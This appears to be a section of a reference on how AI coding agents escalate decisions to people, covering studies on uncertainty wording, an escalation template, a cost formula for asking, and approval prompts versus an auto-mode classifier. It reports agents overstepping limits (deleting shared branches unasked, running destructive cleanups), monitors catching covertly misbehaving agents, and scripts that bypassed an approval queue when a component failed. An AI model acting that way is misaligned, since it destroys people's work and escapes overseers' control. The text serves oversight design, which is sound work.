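In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, and some of them were shown answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants agreed with it less often, had less confidence in it and gave more correct answers. They seemed to do better because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not establish that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be nearly the same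 size.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by particular phrases:

| Wording | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

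The percentages are all multiples of four, as they would be with 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be chance, but the jump from 4% to 52% is not. These readers treated doubt almost as a reason to ignore the answer, and a plain answer with no claim of certainty did as well as "fairly sure".

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers and colleagues studied what readers infer from explanations. Participants read three language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with the models' internal confidence. They looked at calibration (whether answers that people rated 80% likely to be right were right about 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether people rated right answers higher than wrong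 ones).

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, the explanations expressed different degrees of certainty. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, participants' judgements became more accurate for all three models, but participants generally remained worse calibrated than the models.

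The researchers applied that selection to judgements they had already collected, so they did not test a system that adjusted its wording as people used it. Participants in these studies also judged answers to questions, and none had to approve an action. The safest lesson for an agent's request is to keep it short, because a long justification can win approval without making the action safer.

### What an escalation message should contain

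Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says that when an agent needs a person to decide, it should name the outcome at stake, ask a question the person can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one, and explain why the system cannot decide alone.

One of the incidents in Anthropic's log shows how this could work. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Suppose that it had asked first, but vaguely: "I found some old branches and I'm not completely sure about these. Should I go ahead?" The user cannot tell what would be lost, or what "go ahead" covers. With invented details, a message based on Jarmak's list might contain:

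| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Outcome at stake | Deleting all 14 old branches on the shared server could permanently destroy work in 3 of them that exists nowhere else. |
| Question | Shall I delete only the other 11? |
| Options | Delete the 11; delete all 14; delete only the copies on your computer. |
| Recommendation | Delete the 11, whose work is already in the main version. |
| Why I cannot decide | "Clean up" did not say whether to include shared branches, and I can't tell whether your colleagues need these 3. |

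The new message replaces "not completely sure" with a specific gap in the agent's knowledge, which the user may be able to fill. The user can also check the message by opening the three branches. It still leaves out the time left, one of the elements listed at the start of this reference. That hardly matters for old branches, but it would matter if the agent were asking about a server running out of memory.

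The list is based on practice. Jarmak uses it to run a group of agents and states that its effects on reviewers' time, the depth of their reviews and missed defects have not been measured. The research cited alongside it supports parts of the approach. In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking took less effort or errors cost more. Kale and colleagues (2025) found that sending people only the cases a monitor had selected raised detection by about 15% over having them review everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Their study tested agents that were covertly misbehaving, not coding agents asking ordinary questions.

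Other evidence raises doubt about whether an agent should include a recommendation. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reduced reliance on wrong AI advice with measures that made people think for themselves, but explanations did not reduce it. One such measure is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. If the agent's first message includes a recommendation, the person sees the AI's answer before forming their own. For a routine choice, the convenience probably outweighs the risk of over-reliance. For an irreversible one, the agent could present the options first and recommend one only after the user has chosen. Participants in the experiment liked the most effective measures least, so developers would probably accept delaying the recommendation only for rare decisions.

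### When an agent should ask

An agent could ask whenever its confidence is low, or whenever the action would be hard to undo. The calculation used for stopping a train shows how the two fit together. Let p be the probability that the user does not want the action, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, C the cost of interrupting the user, and d the probability that the user would stop an unwanted action when asked. Asking is worth its cost when

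pdL > C, or equivalently p > C/(dL).

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of work and a wrongly deleted branch takes 1,000 minutes to recreate. If the user always notices a mistake, the agent should ask whenever p, the probability that the deletion is a mistake, is above 0.1%. If the user notices only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, the threshold is about 0.7%. An agent that is 99% sure should ask in either case. For reformatting a file that takes one minute to restore, asking is never worthwhile, even if the agent is only half sure.

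The first test should therefore usually be whether the action can be undone. Software can also check parts of this, such as whether a backup exists, whereas models often judge their own work inaccurately. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* likewise bases the need for monitoring on the stakes, how reversible the action is, and the agent's tools and memory. It does not treat the agent's confidence as a separate factor.

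Such a rule might produce few prompts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents on its public service appeared irreversible. Claude made that estimate without seeing the full context of each action, and the share could be much higher for a coding agent on a company's servers. Agents also misjudge reversibility, and may mistake a shared database for a test copy or run a cleanup command that deletes the source code.

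Low confidence is a more useful trigger for asking when a misunderstanding would waste work without destroying anything. In the survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. They stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

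### The case for fewer prompts

The best argument for fewer prompts is that people stop reading them. If attention falls over a session, each prompt about a harmless command makes the user more likely to approve the next dangerous command. The auto mode classifier, by contrast, blocked at the same rate however long the session was. Constant interruptions also lead some users to switch off every check, which is worse than using a classifier that misses 17% of unauthorised actions.

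Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

There are good reasons to keep some prompts. A careful user who knows the project may do better than the classifier, and Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. A user may also know that a job belongs to a colleague when nothing in the session shows it. Different people make different mistakes, but a weakness in one classifier affects everyone who uses it, so an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

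These objections justify asking users about decisions where they know something the system doesn't or where the loss would be severe, but not about every command, because the evidence suggests that few users review carefully when asked that often. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This division is reasonable as long as the remaining prompts are rare and show what the action would do.

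### Whether the agent should wait

An agent that keeps working while it waits for a reply may build on a decision that the user later rejects. If it stops everything, one unclear question can hold up hours of unrelated work. Jarmak therefore recommends that operators specify in advance what pauses (the action, the task, the code repository or every agent), what the agent must not do in the meantime, and which decision lets it resume.

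In the branch example, the agent should pause the deletion and anything that depends on it. It could meanwhile carry on with reversible work, such as running tests. Jarmak's agents similarly continue with mechanical tasks and collect questions for a person to answer in the morning.

The facts may change before anyone answers. If a colleague adds work to one of the 11 branches overnight, a person who says "yes" in the morning approves a deletion that is no longer safe. The agent should check whether the branches still match its description and ask again if they don't.

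An agent waiting for approval also has to stay paused when part of the system fails. Jarmak built a queue to stop agents from taking certain actions without a person's approval, but an audit found ways around it. When a required component was missing, some scripts continued as if someone had approved the action.
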